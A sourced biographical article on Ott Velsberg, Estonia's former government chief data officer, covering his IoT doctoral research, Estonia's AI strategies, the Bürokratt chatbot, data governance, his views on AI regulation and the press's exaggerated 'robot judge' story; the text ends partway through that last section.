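# Ott Velsberg: career of Estonia's former government chief data officer

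## Education and doctoral research at Umeå University

Ott Velsberg is an Estonian researcher in information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computing. He served as Estonia's government chief data officer from 2018 until spring 2026. He started a doctorate at Umeå University in northern Sweden before that appointment and finished it in 2021. He therefore published much of his work on how governments adopt new technology while helping the Estonian government do so.

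Estonia has fewer than 1.4 million people and offers nearly all of its public services online. Residents use an identity card with a chip, or a mobile equivalent, to log in and to sign documents with the same legal force as a handwritten signature. The services rely on many separate databases. Different bodies keep the population register, the tax records and the health records, and no central store holds copies of everything. X-Road, a data exchange layer in operation since 2001, connects these databases. When the tax office needs a fact from the population register, its system sends a request over X-Road. The register's system checks that the tax office is entitled to the answer and returns it, and both sides keep a signed log of the exchange. The aim, which officials call the once-only principle, is for people to give the state each piece of information only once.

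This works only if agencies describe their data in compatible ways, keep it accurate and agree on who may see what. The government chief data officer is responsible for getting them to do so, and coordinates how ministries and agencies manage, share and use data while each keeps its own databases. In Estonia the role also covered AI policy. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists open data, privacy, data architecture and the once-only principle among the areas he coordinated in its profile *Ott Velsberg*.

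### The degree

The OECD says Velsberg has a PhD in informatics from Umeå University, and Swedish records support this. The university's profile page *Ott Velsberg* lists his 2021 thesis, *In the age of IoT: exploring public sector smartness*, as number RR-21.02 in its series of research reports in informatics. The Swedish Research School of Management and IT, a national programme for doctoral students, lists it as its thesis no. 137 in *Doctoral thesis defences and theses*, also under Umeå's informatics department. Neither institution gives the day of the defence or names his supervisors. He presumably had an earlier degree, since Sweden normally requires one for doctoral study, but no reliable record shows where he took it or in what subject.

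Some biographies name a second university besides Umeå. The European Science-Media Hub, the European Parliament's service for science journalism, describes him on its *Scientist* page as a doctoral researcher at both Umeå and Uppsala. The most likely reason is the research school. Its *Annual Report for the Academic Year 2018/2019* lists Uppsala University as the host and Umeå as one of 13 member institutions, and shows that doctoral courses took place in Uppsala. Students nevertheless write and defend their theses at their home universities. A doctoral student at Umeå could therefore have had a real tie to Uppsala without taking a degree there, and nothing in the Swedish records points to a joint degree.

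### The thesis and its warning

Velsberg's doctoral project, *Creating Smart Public Services with the Internet of Things*, began on 1 March 2017, according to Umeå University's project page. The Internet of Things (IoT) means physical objects with sensors and network connections that send data about their surroundings, such as a bus stop that shows when the bus will come or a thermostat that reacts to how many people are in a public building. The page lists the public sector, "mainly Estonian municipalities", as the project's outside members, so Velsberg had partners among the kind of bodies he was studying.

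*In the age of IoT* aims to identify how local governments use Internet of Things devices and what "smartness" results. In this literature, smartness means the qualities a public service is supposed to gain from new technology, such as efficiency and transparency. Velsberg distrusts the optimism in the word. He describes smartness as a technology-centred view that public bodies become more resilient by adopting any new technology, and he warns that they may play down both the technology's risks and the organisational changes they would have to make for it to work.

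The thesis consists of a cover paper and four research papers and draws on two multi-site case studies in Northern Europe. These were presumably his study of winter roads in Estonia and a survey of municipalities in five countries, since he published articles on both.

### Snowploughs

The road study is the clearest example of what Velsberg meant. Estonian municipalities must clear snow and ice from their roads in a set order of importance and within fixed times. They hire contractors to do the ploughing, and one municipal official, who often has other duties, checks the work. For years that official worked by telephone. If a resident asked when a plough would come, the official called the contractor, who asked the maintenance manager, who asked the driver, and the answer came back the same way. In the winter of 2012/2013, municipalities began to require contractors to put tracking devices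 on their vehicles.

Velsberg, Westergren and Jonsson (2020) studied the use of tracking devices in winter road maintenance vehicles in *Exploring smartness in public sector innovation*, an article in the *European Journal of Information Systems*. The devices recorded a vehicle's location and speed, its fuel level and consumption, and the dose and spread of road salt. They also recorded whether the plough blade or the salt spreader was in use and, through a card reader, who was driving. The data went over the mobile network to a server, where the municipality and the contractor could follow each vehicle live or replay its route later.

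Velsberg gathered all the material himself between March and December 2017. The researchers had written to every municipality in the country, 202 at the time. Of the 81 that replied, 30 used the IoT for winter roads, and all 30 took part. He interviewed 34 people responsible for the roads there and five maintenance managers from private contractors. The interviews lasted 42 minutes on average. He also collected 159 documents, watched officials use the system and, in 19 municipalities, rode with them to look at the roads.

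The three researchers then sorted the material using a framework by the smart-city scholars Nam and Pardo. Its four dimensions are efficiency, effectiveness, transparency and collaboration. Each has an internal side, which covers the workings of the municipality, and an external side, which covers its dealings with residents and companies.

The system improved efficiency, meaning the ratio of results to the time and money spent. Officials no longer had to drive behind a plough to check whether it was working, and contractors wrote their invoices from the vehicle reports the system produced. The devices raised the hourly price of ploughing, but the hours fell enough to lower the total bill. Drivers stopped taking unannounced breaks and followed better routes. Officials could also send the most suitable plough ahead of an ambulance.

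Contractors undermined the service's effectiveness by finding ways around the sensors. The system showed that a plough was out on the road but not how high its blade was, so some drivers raised the blade, which saved fuel but left the snow uncleared. Officials responded with speed alerts, since a vehicle going too fast was probably not ploughing. Some municipalities went further and replaced hourly or flat fees with a price per clearing cycle, based on the maximum time needed to clear a district, the type of vehicle and its hourly rate. Velsberg, Westergren and Jonsson report that this cut costs by a factor of three and improved quality by a factor of two. They give no cost breakdown or definition of quality, and they write elsewhere in the article that only a few municipalities used the technology to its full potential, so the figures should not be applied to all 30.

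The results on transparency were the most mixed. Vehicle records let officials justify their spending and rebut the charge that they had the roads to their colleagues' homes cleared first. One official noticed a plough standing for 20 minutes on a remote forest road and told the contractor, who found that the driver had stolen fuel. A few municipalities put the live map on their websites, partly to stop the phone calls. Residents then used it to find the ploughs and intercept the drivers, demanding that their own road be cleared first, although the drivers had no authority to leave their routes. At least one municipality took the information down. Some drivers "forgot" to switch the device on.

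Officials began to send instructions straight to the nearest driver instead of going through the contractor's maintenance manager. Some municipalities and contractors also pooled what they knew about a district, such as where blizzards hit hardest, so that a new driver could see it on the dashboard. Only five of the 30 used the system to work better with contractors in this way. Open information also caused friction inside the municipality. One official had to explain to colleagues why the municipality was paying for devices on standby in a November without snow.

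The researchers marked 615 passages in the material, 204 of them on efficiency, 173 on effectiveness, 126 on collaboration and 112 on transparency, and took this as proof that the IoT can increase all four. The counts are weak support for that conclusion, because they show only how often a subject came up, and the interview questions had been written to cover exactly these subjects. The researchers also rank transparency above collaboration in their discussion, which contradicts their own count. The incidents are better evidence, because they show how a gain came about and what its drawbacks were, but nearly all of them come from the people doing the monitoring. Velsberg interviewed no drivers, and the researchers list the lack of residents' views and the restriction to one technology in one country as limits. The sample also leaves out every municipality that had not adopted the devices.

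The interviews ended in December 2017, before Velsberg's appointment as government chief data officer. The journal received the manuscript in March 2018 and accepted it in April 2020, so at least part of the revision took place while he was in office. The authors declared no conflict of interest.

### From one service to 337 municipalities

A study of keen adopters cannot show how common such changes are. For *IoT Triggers*, Velsberg, Jonsson and colleagues (2021) used interviews covering 337 municipalities in Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden. They found the public sector still at an early stage. Where municipalities did use the IoT, they saw it lead to four kinds of change: officials knew more about what was happening around them, created new value from data, rethought how their organisations were built, and financed services in ways that favoured innovation. The ploughs offer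 examples of at least the first three, in the live map, the new payment formula and the official who bypasses the manager. Velsberg and his colleagues also warn that municipalities that don't change their working habits risk getting stuck in small improvements.

The data probably came from a project that Umeå's informatics department ran from November 2017 with about one million Swedish kronor from Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency. According to Vinnova's *Internet of Things in the Public Sector Step 2*, the project was to give an overview of public-sector IoT in Northern Europe, make an international comparison, and help build the brand of IoT Sweden, the innovation programme that paid for it. The findings are hardly promotional, though. In *In the age of IoT*, Velsberg concludes that municipalities were mostly exploring, prototyping and piloting, that adoption differed considerably from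 what earlier theoretical work had suggested, and that the available products did not meet the sector's needs. IoT was most commonly used in transport and infrastructure, and little used in education and care.

He had reached a milder version of this view earlier, in *The Outcomes of the Implementation of Internet of Things*, a conference paper he wrote alone (Velsberg, 2018). He found that Internet of Things devices had brought public value beyond efficiency, but called for more research on how public bodies could use them for more than automating existing work.

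The thesis also gives practical advice on ethics. Velsberg recommends focusing on purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose it was collected for), control over data, and data management. The road study shows why a municipality might need such rules. Equipment that officials introduced to check whether roads were clear also showed them who was driving, where they stopped and for how long.

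### Research while in office

Velsberg kept his link with Umeå after his doctorate. The university lists him as a visiting researcher, and a 2022 conference biography, MyData's *Ott Velsberg*, describes him as an associated researcher there and as the person in charge of Bürokratt, Estonia's state virtual assistant, which lets people access public services by chat or voice.

That responsibility is relevant to Velsberg's best-placed later publication, *Public Encounters and Government Chatbots* (Alishani, Homburg and Velsberg, 2025), which appeared in July 2025 in *Public Administration Review*, a leading journal in its field. "Public encounters" is the scholarly term for occasions on which citizens deal directly with the state. The article examines early experience with government chatbots, asks what officials and scholars should expect from them, and looks for gaps in knowledge about such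 encounters. Because it is exploratory, it cannot settle whether a particular chatbot serves people well.

One of the three authors was therefore the official responsible for a system of the type the article discusses. This is useful because few academics know from the inside how a government builds and runs a chatbot. It also gave him a stake in how the technology is perceived, and readers should allow for that where the article relies on judgement about what chatbots will be good for.

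His two co-authors, Alishani and Homburg, have since published an experiment without him, *When citizens meet the chatbot* (2025). They used survey vignettes, short descriptions of a situation whose details vary between respondents, to find out when people in Estonia would use a government chatbot. Respondents were more inclined to use one if they thought it useful or trusted technology. Privacy worries were related to their intentions when the chatbot was to carry out a service, but not when it only gave information. People may behave differently with a real chatbot than they say they would in an imagined situation, but the privacy result still matters for projects like Bürokratt, which is meant to deliver services as well as answer questions.

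## Appointment, work in government and later roles

Velsberg joined the Estonian government in 2018 and became its first chief data officer. The closest source to an official record of his appointment, the European Commission's *Digital Government Factsheets Estonia 2019* (2019), lists him among several new office-holders but gives no starting date. The post was probably new. The Commission's *eGovernment infographic* (2018) described a reorganisation at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications and named the teams in its new Government CIO Office. The teams covered law, financing, cybersecurity policy and other subjects, but none was for data.

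Accounts differ on when Velsberg became chief data officer. Dailey (2025), in *Estonia's Vison for a Data and AI*, and Plantera (2026), in *What it takes to get AI working in government*, write that he joined the government in 2018. Plantera's article is based on a podcast interview in which Velsberg recalls starting one of his projects "at the end of 2018". The speakers' agency Thinking Heads says he has held the post since 2019, and Thian, in *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’*, also places the appointment around then. Velsberg's recollection makes 2018 the better date, though strictly that is when he joined the government, and he may have received the title a few months later.

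None of these accounts mentions an earlier job. Velsberg was 28 when FST Government, an Australian publisher and conference organiser, interviewed him in 2019. He had spent most of 2017 on fieldwork for his doctorate.

Siim Sikkut, the government chief information officer from 2017 to 2022, was responsible for Estonia's digital policy as a whole, according to CoinGeek's *Why governments must go digital and dare to fail* (2025). He was also the ministry's deputy secretary general for IT and telecoms. In that role he set strategy and launched the main development projects, according to EmTech MENA's conference biography *Siim Sikkut*. Kert Kingo was the minister of foreign trade and information technology in 2019.

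In an early interview, GovInsider's *Estonia’s Chief Data Officer plans an AI-powered government*, Velsberg said his team helped agencies think through their AI projects and paid for them, while private companies built them. He later told Thian that, since 2019, every supported project has had to assess its effect on data protection, deal with cybersecurity risks, check the quality of its data and use the data only for its stated purpose. An agency that paid for its own project still had to obey the law, but it didn't need his approval for a grant.

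### The Kratt strategy

In August 2018, Estonia's economic affairs ministry and the Government Office formed an expert group to propose how the public sector should adopt AI applications, according to França's (2026) University of Tartu master's thesis, *Democratic Legitimacy of algorithmic public services across Citizen–System Interfaces*. It is unclear whether Velsberg was working in government by then. The first national AI strategy, which covered 2019 to 2021, is often called the Kratt strategy. A kratt is a creature of Estonian folklore that works for its master, and the state uses the name for AI applications in public services. The government later issued strategies for 2022–2023 and 2024–2026.

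*Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025), by the National Audit Office of Estonia, is the best independent account of their results. In preparation for a joint European audit, the office sent a questionnaire to 58 ministries and other large public bodies. Of the 48 that replied, 20 had built AI tools. The agricultural registers board uses satellite data to detect whether farmers have mowed their fields, the tax board looks for fraudulent VAT refunds, and the parliament uses speech recognition to transcribe its sittings.

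The Unemployment Insurance Fund has a tool that estimates how likely a jobseeker is to find work within six months. Job matching was one of Velsberg's favourite early examples. GovInsider repeats press figures on how many people still had work after half a year: 72% where an algorithm had suggested the job, but only 58% where a human adviser had done so. The difference can't be credited to the algorithm without knowing whether the two groups were alike.

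Velsberg also promised in 2019 that the state would offer basic AI components free for anyone to use. The state did so, and the auditors found several in the government's public code repository. These included an anonymiser from the Information System Authority (RIA), which builds and runs much of the state's shared digital infrastructure, and translation and speech tools from the University of Tartu.

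The government did less well at carrying out the strategies. The economic affairs ministry had not prepared any reports on their implementation, so there is no official account of how much of each plan the government completed. One known missed target was a roadmap for shared AI infrastructure, which the 2022–2023 strategy called for by September 2023. The next strategy postponed it by a year, and it still did not exist in May 2025.

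Funding was another problem, because EU grants pay for most new AI tools but usually not for their upkeep. If an agency cannot cover upkeep from its own budget, the tool becomes outdated. The 2024–2026 strategy sets aside €60 million for AI, with €12 million for building applications and the rest for areas such as research, training and language technology. Of the 48 agencies, 37 had no AI strategy or action plan of their own.

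### Data governance and open data

Early on, Velsberg was also concerned about the state of the government's data. In the GovInsider interview, he compared it to an unsorted box of toys. Each ministry described its data in its own way, and many did not know exactly what they held. He wanted every agency to have a data steward who would have an overview of its datasets, look after their quality and decide who could use them. He also wanted Statistics Estonia, the national statistics office, to set common standards for the rest of government.

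*Eesti andmehalduse juhtimise tegevuskava* (2020), the national data governance plan published by Statistikaamet (Statistics Estonia), came out of a working group from three ministries, the statistics office, RIA, the data protection inspectorate and the IT industry's association. Velsberg was the only member from his ministry, while the justice ministry sent three. The group agreed on principles that included an overview of every agency's datasets, standard descriptions, quality control and a steward for the data.

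In February 2021 he reported on progress to the Statistics Council with an expert from the statistics office. The slides, *Ülevaade riigi andmehalduse tegevuskavast 2020-2025* (Velsberg and Berendsen, 2021), give his title as "Eesti andmete juht", roughly "head of Estonia's data". According to the slides, a request from Statistics Estonia led the government to add a strand on public digital services to its post-pandemic recovery plan. Thinking Heads calls Velsberg the "primary architect" of the ministry's data governance policies. That may be fair within the ministry, but the national plan had several architects.

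Whether the data got better is harder to say. Most organisations had no data stewards when Velsberg arrived, and Plantera writes that this has changed and that data quality has improved too. The National Audit Office also found that several agencies had appointed data managers and that the government had issued guidelines and held training, but it saw no significant progress on quality. Of the 48 organisations surveyed, 38 rated their own data as satisfactory or poor, and a third did nothing to assess or improve it. A single survey can't show a trend, and an agency that has started to examine its data may well judge it more harshly than before. Still, Velsberg's side offers no figures to counter those of the auditors.

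Velsberg admitted in 2019 that Estonia was behind on open data, meaning data that anyone may download and reuse. He said this was a side effect of X-Road, which let Estonian agencies exchange data privately, while agencies elsewhere had to publish data to share it with each other. As a result, he said, only companies and citizens in Estonia needed open data. He told FST Government that the amount available had more than doubled within a year, and that the state would now publish data on request.

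By 2025 the programme had a new action plan and more than €1 million for over ten public-sector projects, according to the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu (2025). In June that year the government launched a new portal that covers restricted as well as open data and explains how to access each.

Velsberg seems to have cared most about the consent service, which lets people give companies access to data the state holds about them. A bank, for example, can process a loan application in minutes because the applicant no longer has to collect documents the government already has. He started working on the service at the end of 2018. In 2025 he told Thian that people had already given more than a million consents, mainly in banking and healthcare, though the service got its regulatory basis only in March 2026.

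The data tracker, which shows people which government systems have accessed their personal data, was also slow to spread. Velsberg recalled that most agencies opposed it when he started. In 2026 there were plans to add it to more than 60 information systems.

### Bürokratt

Bürokratt was the most ambitious of these projects. Government Transformation Magazine's *Estonia’s CDO on becoming AI-powered* describes plans for a voice assistant that would help people apply for a driving licence or borrow a library book. Eventually, people were to get everything they needed from the state in one conversation, whichever agencies were involved.

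According to França, the project was developed and tested in 2020 and 2021 and launched in 2022, with a network of chatbots on agency websites from 2023. The economic affairs ministry led the project and RIA implemented it, with EU funding and help from companies such as Net Group, Texta and Microsoft. França calls Velsberg the project's sponsor, which describes his role better than the conference biography that puts him in charge, because another agency built it.

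The early chatbots were laborious to run because staff at each agency had to teach them questions and answers by hand. The newer version uses a large language model that answers from relevant material it finds in sources the agency has chosen. According to Liutkevičius's (2025) slides, *Läbipaistvad ja privaatsed TI-assistendid riigisüsteemides*, it was live on one agency's website in September 2025 and more than ten other agencies were testing it. Liutkevičius, who headed the division for AI and innovation behind this work, reported very good feedback. Three years after the launch, Bürokratt was still a set of separate chatbots built on the same software, because the developers were still working on the components that would let them work together.

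The National Audit Office reported in May 2025 that Bürokratt had cost more than six million euros and that ten public organisations were using it. The auditors called it the most widely used Estonian AI tool among the bodies they surveyed, and noted that the quality of its answers depended largely on how much work each agency put into training it. Hosting costs about €150 a month per institution, plus charges for the language model, according to Apolitical's *Bürokratt*, a case study written with AI assistance.

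Velsberg came closest to replying that autumn, when he told Thian that Bürokratt had integrated services across 18 organisations and that more would follow. The higher number may reflect new users, or it may include organisations that were only testing. Neither number measures whether people get what they came for, and Apolitical found few published results on that. The case study also describes coordination between agencies as the hard part because not every institution was ready to join.

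França's criticism is different and concerns democratic control. Ministers and national strategies firmly supported Bürokratt, but the documents mostly presented the public as users who would benefit from it and seldom as people who could influence or contest how it worked. França relied on published texts, so the analysis would miss consultations that left no public record. Even so, a system meant to become the main way people deal with the state should have a visible complaints procedure.

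In June 2026, RIA still described Bürokratt in modest terms on its *Artificial Intelligence* page, saying that it helps people find information about public services and passes them to a customer service representative if it cannot help.

### A new ministry and the limits of the post

On 1 January 2025 the government moved its digital policy staff from the economic affairs ministry to the new Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, according to the finance ministry's *Justiits- ja Digiministeerium*. Velsberg's formal title there was head of the AI and data division, although he continued to appear abroad as the government's chief data officer.

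The formal title better indicates his authority. The division is one of five in the ministry's digital state department, whose statute is Justiits- ja Digiministeerium's *Digiriigi osakonna põhimäärus* (2025). Under the version in force from 17 November 2025, the division drafts national strategies and guidelines on AI and data, monitors their results, starts new projects, organises shared data services and represents Estonia in international work in these fields. Its head assigns the division's work and reports to the deputy secretary general who runs the department.

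Other parts of the department had several of the strongest powers. The ICT financing division coordinated EU and other foreign funding, the IT law division prepared legislation, and the department as a whole supervised RIA's work on the state information system. The AI and data division could advise, coordinate and set out methods, but the statute gave it no power to order another ministry to clean up its data or adopt a chatbot. Binding rules had to come from higher up, which helps to explain why the consent service took more than seven years to get its regulation. However, the statute covers only Velsberg's last year or so in office, and the division of powers may have been different at the old ministry.

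Velsberg told Plantera that a government needs both a stick and a carrot, meaning central requirements and practical help for the agencies that have to meet them. In 2025 he was working on one such requirement, a rule that would make organisations explain what their AI systems do, what they are for and how they monitor them.

### From a few AI uses to 180

The figure most often cited for Velsberg's time in office is the number of AI solutions "used by the government". ITAPA's *From AI Policy to Public Value* (2026), a session page from a Slovak conference on digital government, reports that it rose from only a few to more than 180 during his tenure. Earlier counts include one in the e-Governance Academy's *AI to empower data-driven decision making in the public sector*, which introduces a podcast from early 2022.

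| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 or 4 | Live uses in the public sector | Velsberg, in FST Government |
| 2019 | 23 | Live uses, with about 14 more projects under way | Velsberg, in FST Government |
| Early 2022 | 80 | Completed cases | e-Governance Academy |
| May 2025 | More than 130 | Entries on the ministry's list, some no longer in use | National Audit Office |
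| May 2025 | Fewer than 30 | Tools in active use at the 48 bodies surveyed | National Audit Office |
| 2026 | More than 180 | Solutions "used by the government" | ITAPA |
| 2026 | Over 220 | Public-sector use cases | Plantera |

The low starting point and the rapid growth in the number of projects are both plausible. The 2022 e-Governance Conference programme gives a target of more than 130 uses by 2022. The ministry had not updated its list for two to three years when the auditors looked at it, so the list must have reached about 130 uses in 2022 or 2023, roughly on schedule.

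But the list records what public bodies have built over the years, including one-off projects and tools they have since dropped. Several specialists told the auditors that some entries were not AI, because they could not learn from data. The auditors' own count has weaknesses too. They write in one place that the surveyed bodies had created about 30 AI solutions, most of them still in testing, and in another that slightly fewer than 30 were in active use. Ten of the 58 bodies did not reply, and smaller organisations did not get the questionnaire.

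The claim of 180 is therefore believable as a running total of projects, but doubtful as the number of tools in use. The total for the whole public sector was surely above 30 and may have risen considerably after May 2025, but no official count comes near 180 working systems.

The savings are also uncertain. Of the 20 bodies that had built AI tools, 95% named a lighter workload for staff as a benefit and 45% named lower costs. The auditors concluded that most tools did not yet offer significant savings, better services or faster decisions. A year later, Plantera put the annual impact of AI in the Estonian public sector at close to €60 million, without explaining the calculation.

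In a discussion of new tools for drafting laws and procurement documents, Velsberg spoke of a plan to save about €97 million worth of work over two years. He said that officials at two ministries spent over 33,000 hours a year writing briefing notes, at a cost of about €700,000. At that hourly rate, €97 million would pay for well over a thousand officials working full-time for two years. If the plan succeeds, a saving that large should be easy to see in staffing or output.

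### Departure and later roles

Velsberg left in the spring of 2026. Plantera, writing after the consent regulation passed in March, calls him the "outgoing" chief data officer. In an order of 29 April, the ministry treated the post of division head as vacant. Neither Plantera nor the event pages that later announced him give a reason for his leaving.

Those pages are also the only evidence for what he did next. An ITAPA speaker page gives his title as Global Lead on Data at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which was founded by the former British prime minister and advises governments. It describes his work there as helping states build digital infrastructure. ITAPA's other announcement, *Keynote* (2026), describes him only as Estonia's former chief data officer. Neither gives a starting date. The title is probably right, because event organisers usually get such details from the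 speaker, but confirmation from the institute would be better evidence.

The Creative Bureaucracy Festival's 2026 programme lists him as "ex Government Chief Data Officer, Otek OÜ". OÜ is the Estonian abbreviation for a private limited company. The biography below it still describes him as holding the government post, so the organisers evidently updated only the title. They do not explain what Otek does or whether Velsberg owns it, works for it or uses it for speaking engagements.

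## Public statements, press attention and recognition

### A government in the background

In interviews, Velsberg most often said that people should not have to apply for something when the state already knows they are entitled to it. In 2019 he gave FST Government the example of driving instructors, who must have a clean driving record in Estonia. Because the state keeps that record, he thought it should issue their permits without an application, and pay welfare benefits the same way. Palmer (2019), in *The Estonian government has an AI*, reports a similar plan for schools. Hospitals record births, so the state can work out when a child will need a school place, and Velsberg pointed out that this hardly required AI.

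Estonia had worked with Microsoft and the World Bank to develop a tool that scanned health records to help doctors decide how often to call a patient in. Velsberg also wanted to offer teenagers exercise advice suited to their stage of development, but told Palmer he wasn't sure they would take it. He said the state would only offer options, and that telling individuals what to do "might happen in China but not in Estonia".

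Velsberg's account of how much control people would have over government services changed over the years. In Trend Hunter's *A Talk with Ott Velsberg, Chief Data Officer of Estonia's Government*, an interview that evidently dates from 2019, he said that anyone who didn't want a service could opt out. In Rutkowska's *Estonia’s AI vision*, a later interview that followed the release of ChatGPT, he wanted people to decide how proactive the state could be and even what types of service it could provide. By 2026, Plantera was describing a state that contacts people only to the degree they permit.

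If people have to opt out, the state acts for everyone who does nothing, including those who would never have filled in a form. Some of those people may miss a benefit if they have to give permission first. Velsberg did not settle in any of these interviews which rule should govern a welfare payment.

The policy has critics in Estonia. *Mugavuse ja vabaduse vahetuskaup ehk Miks Eesti nähtamatu e-riik mind murelikuks teeb?* (2026), an essay in the Estonian cultural weekly Sirp, describes how its writer enjoyed automatic services but became worried while researching them for a master's thesis. State plans call for dealings with the government to become "invisible" by 2030, which the writer sees as trading freedom for convenience. The objection is stronger against services that people must opt out of than against those that need their permission, since people can't refuse a service they haven't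 noticed.

### Practical benefit

In February 2020, Velsberg told the Chatham House magazine *The World Today* that there had to be "business value" in any automation (Philps 2020, *Q&A with Chief Data Officer of Estonia*). He told Trend Hunter that his team looked for this value by holding a workshop with one agency or ministry at a time, listing 35 to 50 of its problems, and working out which ones machine learning could solve before paying for anything. Many proposed projects turned out not to need AI.

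He also thought that replacing a person with a machine produced little value by itself. Automating a traffic count saves a little money, but the larger gain comes from knowing whether a new junction will clear a jam or just move it 100 metres down the road.

In a 2020 keynote for AI for Good, a United Nations programme, Velsberg spoke about failures as well as successes. According to AI for Good's *Hits, misses, and lessons learned*, a project to detect the topics of books in the national library failed because of intellectual property issues. A tool for removing names from documents worked poorly because parents give their children unusual names. One modest success was software that sorted emails by topic for two regulators that had merged and now shared one address, which saved staff from working out who should answer each message.

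His figures were sometimes inconsistent. He told Palmer that the satellite checks on hay fields were more than 85% accurate, but told Trend Hunter roughly 80%. The savings he quoted varied less, from about €650,000 to €665,000. He conceded to Trend Hunter that service quality, unlike money, is not easy to measure.

### The Canberra speech

On 20 November 2019 Velsberg spoke at a conference in Canberra. FST Government, which organised it, reported that he urged Australian legislators to resist "overregulation" of AI.

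He reasoned that a government that regulates AI early does so before it knows what it will use the technology for, and may create excessive bureaucracy and never find out which uses are worthwhile. He thought governments should therefore run practical experiments and bring in regulators only "when the government finds a need". According to FST, he applied the same reasoning to ethics, believing that governments could fully resolve the moral questions only after deploying the technology and testing it in practice. He wanted "the full uptake of AI throughout government", with agencies developing AI themselves, but told officials to keep their expectations modest and treat it mainly as a tool for making services more efficient.

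The reporter called this approach "adopt-first, evaluate later" and wrote that Estonia was deliberately skirting moral debates. Velsberg's quoted words are milder: "Let's try things out and only then consider [regulation]."

The speech fits Estonian legal habits. Nyman-Metcalf explains in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that since the late 1990s or early 2000s, the country has deliberately treated technology as a tool and fitted it into general legislation instead of passing laws on particular technologies. Estonia had also considered giving AI its own legal status and decided against it. "Kratts remain a tool that humans use, thus humans are responsible," Velsberg told Palmer. Data protection rules still applied to agencies even without a special AI law.

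His worry about red tape has some support. In 2025, the National Audit Office of Estonia found that limits on the use of personal data made it harder for public bodies to train and use AI. However, the auditors described the obstacle as an inability to cope with the restrictions, which better legal help might fix without changing the rules.

The best case for early rules is that when a government experiments, the people harmed by its mistakes have often had no chance to refuse. Jobseekers cannot switch to another unemployment fund the way customers can leave a bank whose chatbot gives bad advice. In the same speech, Velsberg described Estonia's ID card as compulsory, saying that having one was "not an option". Trials also tend to reveal only the harms that somebody is looking for, and he later warned in his thesis that public bodies may play down the risks of new technology.

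Others have disputed the premise that law has to wait. In *Playing the shell game with technology* (2025), an interview by the Estonian think tank ICDS, the American legal scholar Ryan Calo rejects the idea that AI is too complex and fast-moving to regulate. The Estonian Internet Foundation has argued that rules have to exist before something goes wrong, because most people care about privacy only afterwards. It says the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, brought clarity once the initial frustration had passed. In Деловые ведомости's *Ученая* (2026), Susan Perry, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI and human rights in Paris, accepts that much about AI is unclear even to its makers. Velsberg had treated that uncertainty as a reason to wait, but Perry wants very clear rules and strict enforcement.

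His argument works well for a tool that detects sea ice or mown grass, where a mistake does little harm and someone can correct it, but it is much weaker where an error could leave a person without an income.

### As the AI Act took shape

*Parandus* (2024), a correction to the European Parliament's position on the EU's AI Act, records that the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and that Parliament adopted its position on 13 March 2024. Velsberg gives no verdict on the Act in his later interviews, but they do show how his general view developed.

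He remained optimistic, telling Rutkowska that the potential of AI to improve lives outweighs the risks, provided there are solid foundations, an understanding of those risks, and a public that knows how the technology affects it. Trustworthy, human-centred AI and data governance was one of the three pillars of the strategy he was then preparing.

He still supported experiments. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, which followed the Tallinn Digital Summit of October 2025, he said that existing laws were not keeping up with new technology and could not anticipate it. His example was a robotics company's self-service pharmacy, which Estonian law does not allow to operate without a pharmacist present. The economic affairs ministry was leading work on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test such products under special legal conditions. A sandbox is more cautious than the idea he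 put forward in Canberra, because parliament has to pass a law before the experiment can start.

In the same interview he advised governments to make their use of AI ethical "with very practical methods" and to be ready to explain how they use people's data, or face a public backlash. By then he was also working on the rule that would require organisations to explain their AI systems. His view had therefore shifted, at least in emphasis, towards setting some conditions in advance, though his team was already attaching data protection conditions to its grants in 2019.

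### Privacy and trust

Velsberg nearly always responded to privacy concerns by pointing to transparency. In Canberra he stressed that Estonians can see when and why the government looks at their data, and he made the same point to Trend Hunter. He credited openness with preserving trust after a problem with the national ID cards, when the number of people using them stayed the same. He told FST Government that it was hard to decide which data was private. His general guideline was to ask the data protection agency before publishing anything that contained private information about citizens.

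He came to think that legal rights were not enough on their own. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, but the copy usually arrives as a plain data table or a PDF. He told Plantera that nobody could turn those into a useful service. He presented the consent service and the data tracker as ways to make such rights usable.

In Canberra, Velsberg was unusually frank that people who can see what the state does with data cannot necessarily refuse. He said people needed a digital identity or an ID card to take part in society. They could still get some services in person, but "we make sure in every possible way that you don't enjoy it", FST Government quotes him as saying. He may have been partly joking, but the remark is hard to reconcile with his later wish, in the interview with Rutkowska, that people should choose how, when and where they deal with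 the state.

His accounts of public opinion also varied. In June 2019 he told Palmer that he hadn't seen any negative reaction to AI in Estonia. Six years later he told The Innovator that in 2018 and 2019 some citizens had been critical because they feared for their jobs, while about a third didn't care much.

### The "robot judge"

Velsberg became widely known abroad for a "robot judge" project that Estonia's justice ministry says never existed. On 25 March 2019 the American magazine *Wired* published an article about AI in the Estonian government, and other outlets summarised it within days. According to Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, *Wired* reported that the ministry had asked Velsberg to design a system to decide claims of less than €7,000. It would analyse legal documents and other relevant information and reach a decision,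 which the parties could appeal to a human judge. The project was reportedly in its infancy and would probably start later that year with a pilot on contract disputes. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said this might be the first time anyone had given AI the authority to decide.

Retellings soon dropped the caution or added details:

- On 26 March, Transitions Online's *Press Enter if Guilty* (2019) announced that Estonia "now wants to employ AI judges".
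- Tangermann, in *Estonia is Building a “Robot Judge” to Help Clear Legal Backlog*, wrote that the ministry had "officially" asked for the system.
- On 28 March, VareseNews' *L’intelligenza artificiale entra in tribunale* (2019) attributed the request to the justice minister, Urmas Reinsalu. The Italian site did make clear that nobody had written the algorithm yet.
- A day later, Bournemouth University's *Can AI be a fair judge in court?* (2019) presented Velsberg as the driving force.

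By June, the Romanian newspaper *Libertatea* had reported that AI was already deciding the simplest civil cases and that people contested only 10% of them (Archip, 2019). The headline, *Am fost acasă la primul judecător-robot al lumii!*, claimed a visit to the home of the world's first robot judge. An Estonian university library lists Velsberg among those who answered the reporter's questions.

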